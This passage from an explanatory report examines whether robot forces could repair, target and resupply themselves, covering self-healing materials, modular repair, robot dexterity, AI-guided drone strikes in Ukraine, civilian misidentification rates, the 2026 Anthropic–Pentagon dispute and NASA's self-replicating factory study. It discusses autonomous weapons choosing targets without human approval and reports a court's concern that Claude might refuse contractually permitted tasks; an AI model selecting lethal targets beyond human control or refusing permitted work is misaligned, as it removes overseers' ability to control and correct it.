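Most learning methods of this kind need someone to put the robot back at its starting point after each attempt, so a robot on its own couldn't use them. Konstantinos Chatzilygeroudis, Vassilis Vassiliades and Mouret presented a method that avoids this in *Reset-free Trial-and-Error Learning for Robot Damage Recovery* (2018). Their six-legged robot kept learning while it walked towards a series of targets around obstacles, and it recovered most of its ability to get around after damage such as losing a leg. In 2025, the American startup Skild AI claimed that it had trained one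 control program on about 100,000 different simulated bodies. Its videos, which show attempts the company selected, include robots that carry on after losing part of a leg or having a motor lock.

Changing gait raises the share of failures that a robot can survive, and it needs no spare parts. In the earlier calculation, tolerating any single failed actuator raised the chance of lasting a month from 24% to 59%. But the gait experiments used robots with four or six legs. A humanoid could limp with a stiff ankle, but if it loses a leg it has to crawl. The damage also remains, and the other joints may fail sooner because they have to work harder.

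### Materials that heal

Some materials can close a cut or a hole by themselves. Seppe Terryn and colleagues at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel used one in *Self-healing soft pneumatic robots* (2017) to make a soft gripper, a soft hand and artificial muscles, driven by air pressure. The material is a rubbery polymer whose chemical links break when heated to about 80 °C and form again as it cools. The researchers cut the parts all the way through the skin, heated them and tested them again. The cuts closed completely, and the scars were no weaker than the material around them. The parts recovered nearly all their performance, but a person had to notice the damage and apply the heat.

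In 2025, Ethan Krings, Patrick McManigal and Eric Markvicka of the University of Nebraska–Lincoln presented an artificial muscle that detects and repairs its own punctures. Its lowest layer is silicone filled with tiny droplets of liquid metal. A puncture bursts the droplets, and the metal joins up to form a new electrical path, which reveals where the hole is. The control system sends a stronger current along this path, heating the damaged spot until the plastic in the layer above melts and seals it. The system can then break up the path so that the muscle can detect the next puncture.

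Some artificial muscles work by applying thousands of volts across a thin insulator. A spark through a solid insulator leaves a permanent hole, so in 2018 Eric Acome, Shane Mitchell and colleagues at the University of Colorado Boulder used a liquid instead. The liquid flows back after a spark, and one of their actuators kept working after 50 sparks.

All three groups made soft parts, which would be of little use to the example robot. Nobody has a gear tooth that regrows or a burnt motor coil that repairs itself. Healing skins could still be useful on an ordinary robot's hoses, cable covers and seals, because a split seal lets in water and grit that ruin the joint behind it. The healing material would serve as preventive maintenance, raising the joint's MTBF rather than repairing it.

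### Replacing modules

If a broken part can't be healed, the robot has to replace it. This is easiest when the robot consists of many identical modules, because any spare can replace any broken one. *Comprehensive Survey of Evolutionary Morphological Soft Robotic Systems* (Alattas, Patel and Sobh, 2017) divides this repair into three steps: the robot detects the faulty module, ejects it, and replaces it with a spare. The robot therefore needs spare modules and the ability to change its own shape.

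Lipson, one of the researchers behind the self-modelling robot, later took part in an experiment of this kind at Columbia University. *Robot Metabolism* (Wyder, Bakhda and colleagues, 2024) describes a module built there called the Truss Link, a motorised bar that weighs 280 grams and can extend from 28 to 43 centimetres. Each bar has its own battery, and the magnets at its ends turn freely, so two bars can join at almost any angle without lining up first. One bar can only crawl forwards and backwards, but several together can form more capable robots.

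In the main experiment, six separate bars formed a triangle and a three-pointed star, which joined to make a flat diamond with a tail. The diamond crawled off a small ledge, leaned on an obstacle and folded itself into a tetrahedron, a pyramid with a triangular base. The tetrahedron then picked up a seventh bar and used it as a walking stick, which made it about two-thirds faster down a slope. In further tests, robots rejoined after an impact knocked them apart. A tetrahedron with a walking stick also dropped a dead bar and replaced it with one it found nearby, which completes two of the three steps of a repair.

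A person detected the fault and handled most of the other steps. An operator at a keyboard controlled the bars in every physical experiment, either directly or by starting short programmed movements. The researchers also built the ledge and the obstacle where simulations had shown they would help the robot fold up. So the experiments showed that these bodies can grow and replace parts, but not that software can manage the process.

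The robots are also very slow and weak. Judging by the speeds in the paper, the tetrahedron with the walking stick moved downhill at about 3 millimetres a second, or 11 metres an hour. Making the robots bigger would be difficult, because their weight grows in proportion to the number of bars, while the strength of the magnetic joints grows more slowly. Joints where more than four bar ends met were prone to failure.

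Wyder and colleagues argue that copying people and animals is a dead end for self-maintaining robots, which should be built from modules instead. Their argument is reasonable for repair, but every connection between modules adds weight and can break. A magnet that releases easily enough for a robot to shed a failed limb would also release when the robot tried to lift something heavy. Bolts are better for a strong robot, but a person or machine has to undo them.

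### One robot repairing another

A robot with a broken arm may not be able to replace the arm itself, but a second robot could. Machines have been servicing other machines for years in places designed to suit them. The Israeli company Airobotics sells a ground station in which a robotic arm changes a drone's battery and equipment after it lands. The arm's task is simple because the drone always ends up in the same position and the battery slides out in a straight line.

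Small laboratory robots have gone further and repaired each other. At Johns Hopkins University, Gregory Chirikjian's group built Hex-DMR, a team of wheeled robots built from modules that they can remove from each other. A later version carried out such repairs autonomously. Like the drone station, it relied on parts designed for a robot to grip.

Robots also do repairs in orbit, where sending a mechanic is very expensive. In 2014 Dextre, a two-armed Canadian robot on the International Space Station, replaced a faulty camera on the robotic system it belongs to. Controllers on the ground directed the work. Engineers had fitted the station's equipment with standard handles and bolts long before, and the job could take as many hours as it needed.

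The three cases suggest that designers could keep a robot force working by giving every machine a few modules that robot arms in a workshop could swap. The modules would have standard handles, plugs and captive bolts (bolts that stay attached when undone). Industrial arms routinely drive screws and insert plugs, often positioning a tool to within a tenth of a millimetre, but they need to know exactly where the parts are. Swapping modules would fix common faults, such as a dead motor. It would do much less for a bent frame, a cable that has chafed through in an unusual place or a joint full of mud, and a robot that can't walk would need a way to get to the workshop.

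A general-purpose robot mechanic would have to diagnose faults it had not seen before, reach into awkward spaces, feel whether a screw thread had caught, and improvise when a bolt sheared off. No such robot exists, mainly because robots lack good hands.

### The argument about hands

The most prominent sceptic is Rodney Brooks, a former MIT professor who has built humanoids since the 1990s. In September 2025 he argued in *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* that present methods won't give humanoids human-like skill with their hands, however much money companies spend on training them. He makes separate claims about hardware and learning.

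The hardware claim is that nobody has made jointed robot fingers that are robust, strong and long-lasting enough for real industrial work. Engineers have built many human-like hands over several decades, but most working robots still use suction cups or a gripper with two parallel fingers, a design from the 1960s.

Brooks argues that the data used to train humanoids contains too little information about touch. Companies such as Figure and Tesla train them largely by showing them videos of people doing tasks, or by having an operator steer the robot through a task hundreds of times. A video shows where a hand moves but not how hard it presses or what the fingertips feel, and operators steering a robot feel little of this themselves. Brooks cites his colleague Benjie Holson, who estimates that robots trained this way work to a precision of about 1 to 3 centimetres. That is good enough for folding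 a towel, but a common size of bolt is only 4 millimetres across.

Supporters of this kind of training point out that computers learned to recognise speech and label images from huge amounts of data, after years of slow progress with hand-written rules. Brooks accepts this but replies that engineers first had to convert the data into a suitable form. Speech systems, for example, used methods that telephone companies had developed to find out which parts of a sound people need to understand it, and nobody has comparable experience of recording touch.

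There is good evidence that touch matters. The Swedish neuroscientist Roland Johansson filmed a person taking a match from a box and lighting it, which took a few seconds. After he numbed the person's fingertips, they fumbled a lot and took several times as long, even though their sight and muscles still worked. They struggled despite a lifetime of practice, which shows how much a robot without touch has to make up for.

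Results published since September 2025 support the hardware claim better than the one about learning. In its November 2025 account of its year at BMW, Figure said the forearm was the weakest part of its robot. Elon Musk told Tesla's investors in October 2025 that the hand and forearm made up most of the engineering difficulty of its humanoid. Mike LeBlanc, a founder of Foundation, which makes the Phantom, named hands as one of the biggest hardware challenges in an interview for CBN's *Could Robot Warriors Save Lives?* All three companies have an incentive to play down such problems.

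Vision and practice can take robots further than Brooks's argument suggests. In November 2025 the American company Physical Intelligence described robots that improve through practice as well as demonstrations. They made espresso on a professional machine for most of a day, folded laundry in unfamiliar homes and assembled cardboard boxes. Practice more than doubled their output on some of the hardest tasks and roughly halved their failures. A month later the company tried household challenges that Holson had published and Brooks cites, and its robots managed several, including washing a greasy pan. These robots used two-fingered grippers with no sense of touch.

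In January 2026, Figure showed its newer robot, Figure 03, unloading and reloading a dishwasher in one four-minute run without human control. The robot has touch sensors in its fingertips and cameras in its palms, and in other clips it unscrewed a bottle cap and picked a single pill out of a box. Engineers can evidently start to add touch, if that is what robots lack. But the footage comes from the company and doesn't show how often the robot failed.

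None of these tasks is a repair. Breaking one cup in fifty would be tolerable in a kitchen, but stripping one thread in fifty would eventually ruin a machine, because a single joint may have a dozen bolts. At that rate, a robot would complete a 12-bolt job without damage only 78% of the time, well below the roughly 93% the example robot would need for a good chance of lasting a month.

Forecasts differ. According to Scientific American, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in March 2025 that the remaining problems were a few years from being solved, while Brooks put the first profitable use of humanoids with even minimal dexterity more than ten years away. Both have a commercial interest, as Nvidia sells computers for humanoids and Brooks's company sells warehouse robots on wheels. Military use could come earlier than Brooks's forecast, which is about profitable use, because an army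 might pay for a slow and expensive robot mechanic to avoid sending a person under fire.

### Humanoids as drone mechanics

LeBlanc told CBN that the most enthusiasm for Foundation's robots so far had been for aircraft maintenance, especially of drones. He proposed that if the American military spread large drones around the Pacific, two humanoids could travel with each one, service it after it landed, then climb back aboard and fly on to the next base.

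A large military drone such as the MQ-9 Reaper can carry well over a tonne, so it could easily carry two Phantom MK2s, which together weigh about 176 kilograms. The proposal also makes sense for existing aircraft, because their panels, fuel caps and tools suit human hands. Refuelling, wiping sensors, checking for leaks and changing a tyre are repetitive jobs with written instructions, the sort of work robots learn first.

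The humanoids would also need maintenance. If each had the 500-hour MTBF from the earlier example and neither could repair the other, the chance that at least one still worked after 30 days of continuous running would be only 42%. They would run far fewer hours if they worked only between flights, and they would last much longer if they could replace each other's joints. But repairing a humanoid is probably harder than servicing a drone, and Foundation, which sells these robots, has not publicly shown one maintaining an aircraft. The MK-1's failed attempt at loading mortar shells is another reason for doubt.

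An air force that wanted to maintain drones without mechanics could also redesign the drones with standard fuel couplings and parts that slide out, as Airobotics did, and put a simple robot arm at each base. A humanoid robot is more attractive when there are many kinds of aircraft and few fixed bases. A small attack drone needs neither kind of robot, since it flies once and destroys itself.

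## Can a robot choose and attack targets without a human?

Software has taken over more of the fighting in small attack drones than in any other new weapon. By 2026 it could handle every step of an attack at least some of the time, but CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* (2026) concluded that nobody had fielded a machine that could carry out an entire attack when given only a goal. A strike by one FPV drone still typically takes three to six people, including a pilot, someone watching the sensor feeds, an engineer and a commander who approves the attack.

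### The steps of an attack

A drone first has to reach the right area. Near the front it often has to do this without satellite navigation, because both armies jam the signals or broadcast false ones. Ukraine's defence ministry explains in Euromaidan Press' *How Ukraine is integrating AI into its long-range drone strike system* (2026) that an onboard computer can work out the drone's position by matching the roads, rivers and contours below to stored satellite images. People still decide where the drone should go. CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* (2025), which draws on dozens of interviews with Ukrainian officials and manufacturers, found that long-range drones usually follow a preplanned route of more than 1,000 waypoints to avoid air defences.

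An autonomous drone that strays off course can attack the wrong target. An expert interviewed for UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication* warned that a drone flying 200 kilometres by itself could go wrong on the way and endanger civilians or its own side. Software that attacks any lorry it sees may be tolerable over an enemy supply road, but not if the drone drifts into the next valley, where the lorries may belong to civilians or friendly forces.

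Once the drone arrives, software has to detect and classify possible targets. CSIS reported that the range of this software had grown from 300 metres to about 1 kilometre in combat, and up to 2 kilometres in ideal conditions. ZIR, a Ukrainian recognition kit about the size of a bar of soap, can distinguish infantry, civilian cars, minivans, lorries, artillery and tanks, according to its maker. Fog, camouflage, inflatable tanks and crowded streets make recognition harder, so developers keep retraining the software on new footage. Even a correct label may not show whether a vehicle is a military target, since soldiers sometimes travel in civilian cars.

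People mostly check what the software has found. Ukraine's Avengers system searches video from drones and cameras and can identify up to 12,000 enemy assets a week, according to The Cipher Brief's *Human vs. Machine*. People then confirm the targets and decide which ones to use scarce ammunition on. The Cipher Brief warns that exhausted analysts may start approving whatever the software suggests, and it recommends treating an approval rate near 100% as a warning sign.

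A human usually has to approve attacks on people and vehicles, but not on drones. Ukraine's Octopus interceptor can destroy an incoming Russian drone without human approval. During a mass attack, a person might take too long to approve each shot, and a mistake is less likely to kill someone because the target has nobody on board.

### Jamming and the last kilometre

Armies automate the final approach mainly because the pilot's radio link tends to fail there. Russian jammers often protect valuable equipment within a radius of 200 to 300 metres, and hills or buildings can block the signal as the drone descends. Ukraine's jamming sometimes cuts off its own drones too. Even a working link can have a delay of two to three seconds, during which a lorry driving at 64 km/h moves 36 to 53 metres.

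The pilots are also in danger. One Ukrainian brigade reported losing up to 70% of its drone operators in one week, according to The Cipher Brief. An army can avoid jamming by connecting the drone to its pilot with a fibre-optic cable, but it still needs a pilot within reach of the cable.

Terminal guidance automates only the final approach to the target. A remote pilot still flies the drone to the area, finds the target and marks it on the screen. Software then tracks the marked object and steers the drone towards it, so the attack can continue if the link to the pilot fails.

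VTC News' *Ukraine nâng cấp UAV AI, tự khoá mục tiêu* describes an attack near the village of Borysivka on a warehouse suspected of housing a Russian drone crew. After jamming brought down two ordinary drones, a pilot called Lipa tried a Bumblebee, a drone with terminal guidance. His navigator confirmed the building by comparing the camera image with a digital map, and Lipa handed control to the drone. It lost its link close to the ground but still hit the warehouse's outer wall. Bumblebees had flown more than 1,000 combat missions by spring 2025, according to their maker.

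The last step, judging the result, also depended on people and a second drone in this case. The second drone's video showed the explosion but not whether anyone inside was hurt. A one-way drone with no radio can't send back even its last images, so an army that relies on such drones may learn very little about their mistakes unless it sends something else to look.

Terminal guidance steers the drone and corrects its course. It doesn't select which building to hit or assess whether hitting it is lawful, but it can make a human decision irreversible. If the software takes control 1 kilometre from the target and the drone flies at 80 km/h, it hits 45 seconds later. If the link fails in that time, nobody can call off the attack when a civilian walks into view.

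Operators told CSIS that missions by small, cheap FPV drones usually succeeded only 10–15% of the time, or 30–50% with highly skilled pilots. According to the CSIS report, autonomous navigation raised the success rate from about 10–20% to 70–80%, so units often needed one or two drones per target instead of eight or nine. These figures come from interviews with soldiers and manufacturers, not from a controlled trial, and a mission counts as a success if the drone lands within a reasonable distance of the aiming point.

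Pilots disagree about how well the technology works. One known as Mex, who hit what appeared to be a Russian tank about 20 kilometres away, said in The Gaze's *AI Targeting Systems Boost Accuracy of Ukrainian Frontline Drones* that he could not have reached it without such guidance. Another, Bohdan of the 110th Mechanized Brigade, told Euromaidan Press that the systems his unit had tested were unfinished and struggled with vehicles on rough ground. The widely used VGI-9 can supposedly hit vehicles moving at up to 80 km/h, so performance probably varies a lot between systems and conditions. Trench Art reports that short-range drones nonetheless got the technology on a large scale from 2025, followed by longer-range fixed-wing drones from 2026.

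### Attacks in which software chose the target

The best-documented case is a Russian attack on a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026. The New York Times report *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI* (Kramer, 2026) describes how a small drone hit a wall and exploded, killing a 19-year-old student and two men. Ukrainian investigators concluded that people had programmed the drone to fly to the station, where its software would pick the exact target, most likely propane tanks.

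The investigators thought so partly because the drones recovered in the city had cameras but no antennas, and none of the six or so that flew in this group was transmitting. The drones also carried small commercial Nvidia computers, which the company identified from photographs. The data on the computer were not encrypted, so Ukrainian specialists could read the stored terrain images and the code, which they said showed what the drone had been trained to attack.

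The code is the crucial evidence, because a drone that flies to preset coordinates doesn't need an antenna either. Only Ukrainian officials, who represent one side in the war, have described the code. Meduza's *NYT* (2026) points out that the reporters saw the wreckage of two other drones, while the article doesn't show the one that killed the three people. Since that drone hit a wall, one can't tell from its flight whether it had recognised a propane tank. The Ukrainian account is still the most likely explanation, but nobody has independently confirmed it.

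Whether the attack was fully autonomous depends on what counts as the target. A person chose the petrol station and, if the account is right, software chose the tank. McAuliffe's *Lethal algorithms* calls this partial autonomy. The drone would still be an autonomous weapon under the Red Cross definition.

Another Russian drone, the V2U, may go further. McAuliffe reports that Ukrainian analysts found an Nvidia computer with decision-making software in recovered V2Us, and that versions from late 2025 had no equipment to communicate with an operator. CSIS calls the V2U fully autonomous, but also describes it as only the closest anyone has come to end-to-end autonomy. Both descriptions can be true if end-to-end autonomy also requires a drone to plan its own route and work out how to achieve a goal.

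Mykhailo Fedorov, Ukraine's former defence minister, made a similar claim, saying that Ukraine had tested drones in Crimea that selected targets independently. Meduza found no reports of deaths from those attacks. In Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled 'Terminator' drones to kill Russian soldiers* (2026), Alexander Kokhanovskyy says that ten fully autonomous quadcopters attacked Russian soldiers in 2024. This claim is less reliable because it comes from a drone maker two years after the event, and no independent evidence has emerged to support it.

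Groups of drones can also divide the work of an attack. According to Firstpost's *Ukraine's 3 AI drones decide when and how to attack Russian military* (2025), three Ukrainian drones decided among themselves when and how to strike. This is a step towards autonomy, but people could still have chosen the targets.

The largest numbers are for the Hornet, which has a range of more than 200 kilometres. A defence source told Janes (2026) that Ukraine had used more than 10,000 Hornets in three months, and that most of the strikes used AI guidance and targeting. The Hornet can detect, track and attack targets by itself, but the source didn't say how often a person had picked the target. If software picked it in only 5% of cases, there would have been about 500 autonomous attacks. That is far more than all the others with public evidence, so the public record could be missing most autonomous attacks.

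### When most people in view are not targets

A recognition system can be accurate and still be wrong about most of the people it marks. Suppose 10 combatants are among 1,000 people in a town. The software catches 95% of the combatants and wrongly marks 5% of everyone else:

combatants marked: 0.95 × 10 = 9.5

others marked: 0.05 × 990 = 49.5

It marks about 59 people, of whom only 9 or 10 are combatants. If a drone attacked everyone it marked, about 84% of its targets would be civilians. The town has 99 times as many civilians as combatants, so even a small error rate causes many civilians to be marked. The table shows how the result changes with the mix of people and the error rate.

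| Combatants among 1,000 people | Share of others wrongly marked | Combatants marked | Others marked | Marks that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5% | 9.5 | 49.5 | 16% |
| 100 | 5% | 95 | 45 | 68% |
| 500 | 5% | 475 | 25 | 95% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 9.5 | 1 | 91% |

Checking each person twice would help if the errors were random. If the software had to mark a person in two independent checks, it would mark about nine combatants and two or three others. But the errors would probably repeat, because a farmer carrying a long tool looks much the same in both images. Enemy fighters can also cause errors deliberately by dressing as civilians.

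The same problem makes some published accuracy figures hard to interpret. CSIS gives a false positive rate of 1.6% for Zvook, a Ukrainian network that listens for drones and missiles. If that means 1.6% of alarms are false, almost all of the network's alarms are real. If it means 1.6% of sounds from other sources set off an alarm, traffic and birds could cause most of the alarms.

The problem is much smaller with tanks in an area that civilians have left. Hardly anything else there looks like a tank, and many of the mistakes would be attacks on decoys or burnt-out wrecks, which waste a drone but kill nobody. Ships and radar stations are also fairly distinctive. An army can therefore reasonably trust the same software in some places but not in others.

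However, recognising an object correctly doesn't make it a lawful or safe target. The software in Zaporizhzhia may have been very good at spotting propane tanks, but the tanks were at a petrol station in a city, where an attack could kill anyone nearby.

### Why the ground is harder

In 2025 CSIS found that Ukrainian companies had barely begun to explore autonomous navigation for ground robots. A drone in open sky meets very few obstacles, but a ground robot has to get past mud, wire, craters and rubble, and one bad decision can leave it stuck.

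A ground robot also sees less than a drone. A camera 1 metre above the ground can't see over a 1.5-metre wall. A drone 100 metres up and 100 metres from the wall can see all but about the first 1.5 metres of ground behind it. Buildings hide people from both machines, but a robot that enters one may have to tell an armed man from a frightened resident 3 metres away, in the dark and within a second or two.

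An autonomous robot in close combat would also have to recognise a surrender and stop its attack without human help. In April 2026 President Volodymyr Zelensky announced that ground robots and drones had captured a Russian position without infantry and that its occupants had surrendered, according to The Decoder's *Ukraine captures a Russian position using only drones and ground robots* (2026). Operators controlled the ground robots in a comparable attack in December 2024. If operators also controlled the robots in the attack Zelensky described, a person watching a screen could have recognised the surrender and stopped the attack.

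Chinese military writers who want armed humanoids have also discussed having a human verify a living target before authorising a robot to fire at it. The discussion appeared in a July 2025 article in the Chinese army's newspaper, The Indian Express reports.

Vision-language-action models, a new kind of robot control software, could solve part of the problem. These neural networks take in camera images and a written instruction and produce motor commands. Developers usually start with a model trained on images and text from the web, then train it on recordings of robots at work. The robot can then try to follow an instruction such as "put the plates in the sink" in a kitchen it has never seen, without code written for that kitchen.

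Physical Intelligence, the company whose robots made espresso, tested a model called π0.5 in real homes in 2025. Its wheeled robot tidied kitchens and bedrooms that were not in its training data, although the company acknowledged that the robot still made mistakes. The results are encouraging for moving and following instructions in unfamiliar places. But the robot could work slowly and try again, and nobody was hiding from it or shooting at it. The model's general knowledge might also help a robot recognise a white flag, but judging whether a wounded man reaching into his jacket wants a bandage or a grenade is much harder. Aaron Johnson, a mechanical engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, told Reuters that battlefields challenge robots in unpredictable ways.

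### Would software make fewer mistakes than soldiers?

Many developers and officers expect robots to choose targets more accurately than soldiers do. Soldiers get tired and frightened, and their skills vary, whereas software can apply the same checks to the ten-thousandth image as to the first. A robot also doesn't need to protect its own life, so it could wait for stronger evidence before firing. Some experts cited by Kramer argue that armies should have to put such systems in their weapons, because ordinary bombs and shells can't detect what they are about to hit.

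The International Committee of the Red Cross cautions that autonomous weapons may struggle to recognise surrender, which can depend on context, conduct and intent. Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) argues that the weapons would put civilians in grave danger. The Ukrainian military analyst Oleksii Hetman told UNN that the software compares camera images with examples it already has and doesn't understand the situation as an operator does.

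The two sides disagree partly because they compare autonomous drones with different alternatives. A drone that can recognise a lorry is probably more discriminating than an artillery shell fired at the same road. It may be much less discriminating than a soldier who has watched that road for a week and knows which lorry brings bread. Autonomous drones could therefore reduce civilian deaths when they replace artillery and increase them when they replace careful pilots.

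Nobody has published error rates for soldiers and software in the same situations, so it isn't known which makes fewer targeting mistakes. The 70 to 80% success rate for guided drones measures how often they reached a target, not whether it was the right one. A software fault will also affect every drone running the program, whereas mistakes vary among human pilots, but a developer who finds the fault can correct it in every drone.

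### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In 2026 the Pentagon and Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude AI models, fought publicly over the reliability of autonomous weapons. The Pentagon wanted to use the models for "all lawful purposes". Anthropic insisted on excluding mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons.

The company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, set out its position on 26 February in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026). He called the partially autonomous weapons used in Ukraine vital and accepted that fully autonomous ones might prove critical to national defence, but argued that the most advanced AI systems were not yet reliable enough to power them. He said he had offered to work with the Pentagon on improving their reliability, but it had not accepted. In an interview broadcast by WBUR (2026),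 he also raised a concern about oversight, because an army of drones or robots would have no human soldiers deciding whom to shoot.

The Pentagon's chief spokesman, Sean Parnell, wrote that it had no interest in using AI for autonomous weapons "that operate without human involvement", according to ClickOrlando's *US military would only use Anthropic's AI technology in legal ways* (2026). The Pentagon objected to a company setting the limits. Salcedo (2026), in *Pentagon's Anthropic Request Is Simple, Common-Sense*, quotes Parnell as saying the Pentagon would not let any company dictate how it makes operational decisions.

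Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, made a more practical argument in an interview reported by SecurityWeek. During three months of negotiations, he presented Anthropic with scenarios such as a Chinese hypersonic missile attack or a drone swarm. The company offered an exception for each, but he said he couldn't predict every way the military might use AI over the next 20 years. His concern is reasonable for missile defence, where people may be too slow to approve each shot. It is a weaker reason to remove the limit on attacks against people, which a contract could treat separately.

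The two positions are closer than they seem, partly because "human involvement" is vague. Someone who launches a drone is involved in its attack even if the drone picks the target, so Parnell's statement could allow weapons that the Pentagon's directive calls autonomous. American policy was also unclear at the time. Human Rights Watch concluded that a January 2026 Pentagon memo had apparently dropped the requirement that operators be able to exercise appropriate human judgement over the use of force, but that September Reuters described such a requirement as still in force.

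On 27 February the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered the Pentagon to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk. Google, OpenAI and xAI accepted the "all lawful use" terms. Anthropic sued, and a federal judge in California found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company, according to TechRadar's *'Illegal and baseless'*. An appeals court in Washington upheld a separate designation by two votes to one on 25 September, Associated Press' *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports. The majority thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear that Anthropic might design Claude to refuse tasks the contract allowed. Neither decision depended on whether AI can reliably choose targets.

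Amodei's warning also applies to different software from that on most Ukrainian drones, which run small image-recognition models on cheap onboard computers. Such a model could spot tanks reliably even if Claude could not. Large models are more likely to matter in command software, which combines reports from many sensors and assigns targets to many weapons. CSIS argues that the definition of an autonomous weapon should cover this software too, because it may soon make the decision to strike. An error in it could send hundreds of drones after the wrong target, even if each drone correctly recognised what it had been told to find.

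## Could a robot force supply and rebuild itself without people?

A robot force loses machines to enemy fire, accidents and wear, so it needs a steady supply of new ones. If it has N robots and each lasts L days on average, it has to replace N ÷ L of them a day. For 10,000 robots that last 30 days:

10,000 ÷ 30 ≈ 333 robots a day, or about 10,000 a month

The force would therefore have to replace all its robots every month, or about 120,000 a year. If workshops could return half of the disabled robots to service, it would need only about 60,000 new ones a year. The 30-day lifespan is an assumption, because neither army in Ukraine publishes how long its ground robots last.

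*Defence Forces complete over 100,000 missions using ground drones* (2026) reports that Ukraine's defence ministry signed contracts for more than 22,000 ground robots between January and late August 2026, almost twice as many as in all of 2025. If 22,000 robots were delivered over a year and each lasted 30 days, they would sustain a force of about 1,800. October's 31,398 missions would have required about 1,700 robots if each had made 18 trips a month, like the heavily used Termit. The two estimates are close, but this proves little, because if each robot had made fewer trips, the missions would have required more robots, and those robots might have lasted longer.

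### Shipments and plans

Nobody makes humanoids fast enough to sustain a force of 10,000 if each robot lasts 30 days. The research firm Omdia put worldwide shipments in 2025 at about 13,000, according to TechNode's *China's AgiBot leads global humanoid robot shipments in 2025, Omdia says* (2026). CGTN (2026) reports that another firm, IDC, counted around 18,000. Omdia credited the Chinese maker Unitree with 4,200 humanoids, while Unitree claimed more than 5,500.

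Output has grown quickly since then. TechNode's *Chinese makers accounted for more than 97% of global humanoid robot shipments* (2026) reports that makers shipped about 19,100 humanoids worldwide in the first half of 2026, while Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Shipments Soar Nearly 300% YoY in H1 2026* (2026) reports more than 22,000. The higher count is about 3,700 a month.

Chinese companies made more than 97% of them in the first half of 2026, the Californian firm Smart Analytics Global estimated, according to GDN Online (2026). The estimate for 2025 was 95%. An army at war with China would have very few other suppliers.

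Most of these robots would also be poorly suited to combat. IDC credited AgiBot, the largest maker in 2025, with roughly 5,200 humanoids, of which only 1,300 were full-size. Counterpoint found that more than 60% of shipments in early 2026 went to entertainment, research and producing training data, and only 13% to manufacturing. TechNode puts the share for industrial and commercial uses at over 70%, but "commercial" may include robots hired out to perform.

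Companies' plans are much larger than their output. Hyundai, which owns Boston Dynamics, intends to put more than 25,000 Atlas robots in its own and Kia's factories by 2028, and to build capacity to make 30,000 a year, according to La Nouvelle Tribune. Humanoid Guide's *Foundation Robotics tests Phantom for military humanoid roles* reports that Foundation, despite its tiny output so far, aims to make at least 40,000 Phantoms a year by the end of 2027. Hyundai's target is easier to believe than Foundation's because Hyundai has factories, suppliers and a use for the robots. IDC's *From Task Execution to Value Creation* (2026) forecasts that the whole industry will ship more than 510,000 robots a year by 2030.

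| Robots | Number | Average per month | Kind of figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoids worldwide, 2025 | 13,000 to 18,000 | 1,100 to 1,500 | Estimated shipments |
| Humanoids worldwide, first half of 2026 | 19,100 to over 22,000 | 3,200 to 3,700 | Estimated shipments |
| Ukrainian ground robots, January to late August 2026 | Over 22,000 | Nearly 3,000 | Contracts signed |
| Humanoids worldwide, all of 2026 | About 60,000 | 5,000 | Forecast |
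| Atlas | 30,000 a year | 2,500 | Capacity target |
| Phantom | 40,000 a year | 3,300 | Company target for the end of 2027 |
| Humanoids worldwide, 2030 | Over 510,000 | 42,500 | Forecast |

If the forecast for 2030 is right, a quarter of the world's humanoid output could replace 10,000 robots a month, but people would still do much of the work of making them.

### NASA's factory on the Moon

To rebuild itself without people, a robot force would have to make its robots' parts, the materials for those parts and the machines that process the materials. The best-known study of this problem is in NASA's *Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (1982), which reports on a ten-week summer project in 1980. Four of the participants designed a lunar factory that could build copies of itself.

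Researchers were interested in self-copying factories because of the effect of copying on output. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004) describes an earlier NASA estimate of how long it would take to make a million tons of solar cells on the Moon. A 100-ton factory would need 6,000 years if it made only solar cells, but less than 20 if it made more factories first.

The 1980 design also began with 100 tons of equipment, which the team called a seed. Robots would dig up lunar soil, a chemical plant would separate it into useful elements, and a workshop would cast and cut parts. Other robots would assemble the parts into new machinery under a roof of solar cells. Freitas and Zachary (1981) assumed the seed would take a year to set up and could then make 100 tons of its own components a year. If its capacity then doubled every year, it would reach about 51,000 tons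 a year after ten years. They estimated about a million tons because they assumed each finished machine would immediately help build the next.

Whether this growth continues depends on closure, the share of its own parts and materials that such a system can make. The NASA team distinguished closure of matter, energy and information. A factory could make all its own parts and power but still depend on people on Earth to control it.

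Closing the gaps is difficult because each new machine may need parts that the factory can't yet make. Suppose the original design has 1,000 kinds of part, and making each kind requires an average of 0.5 new kinds. Those 500 new kinds require another 250, and so on, for a total of 2,000. At an average of 0.9 the total is 10,000, and at 1 or more it grows without limit. NASA's team argued that the total must be finite, since human industry already makes all its own machines, but didn't know how small a self-sufficient machine economy could be.

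Earlier studies of manufacturing in space had estimated that 90 to 96% closure was possible. Researchers call the parts a system can't make for itself "vitamins", because it needs only small amounts of them. NASA's examples include microelectronics, ball bearings and precision instruments.

The last few per cent of closure are much harder to achieve. The team calculated how much lunar soil the factory would have to process to obtain the chemical elements in each kilogram of machinery. For 90% closure, it would need 2 to 14 kilograms of soil. For 100%, it would need 45 kilograms if it used only 18 elements, and nearly 3,000 kilograms if it used the 84 elements of American industry.

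These figures cover only the supply of elements. A factory could have plenty of silicon and still be unable to make a chip, because chips require extremely pure materials and very precise equipment. Freitas and Zachary described how their factory would cast and cut metal parts, but left electronics to a separate study.

### Chips, magnets, bearings and cells

Later designs also don't make their own chips. Borgue and Hein (2020), in *Near-Term Self-replicating Probes*, estimated that a small spacecraft could copy 70% of its mass if it brought its microelectronics with it. *Autonomous Restructuring of Asteroids into Rotating Space Stations* (2023) describes much simpler machines made of 95 to 99% local material. The mission would carry enough vitamins (the parts that can't be made on site) for 3,000 machines, and production would stop when these ran out.

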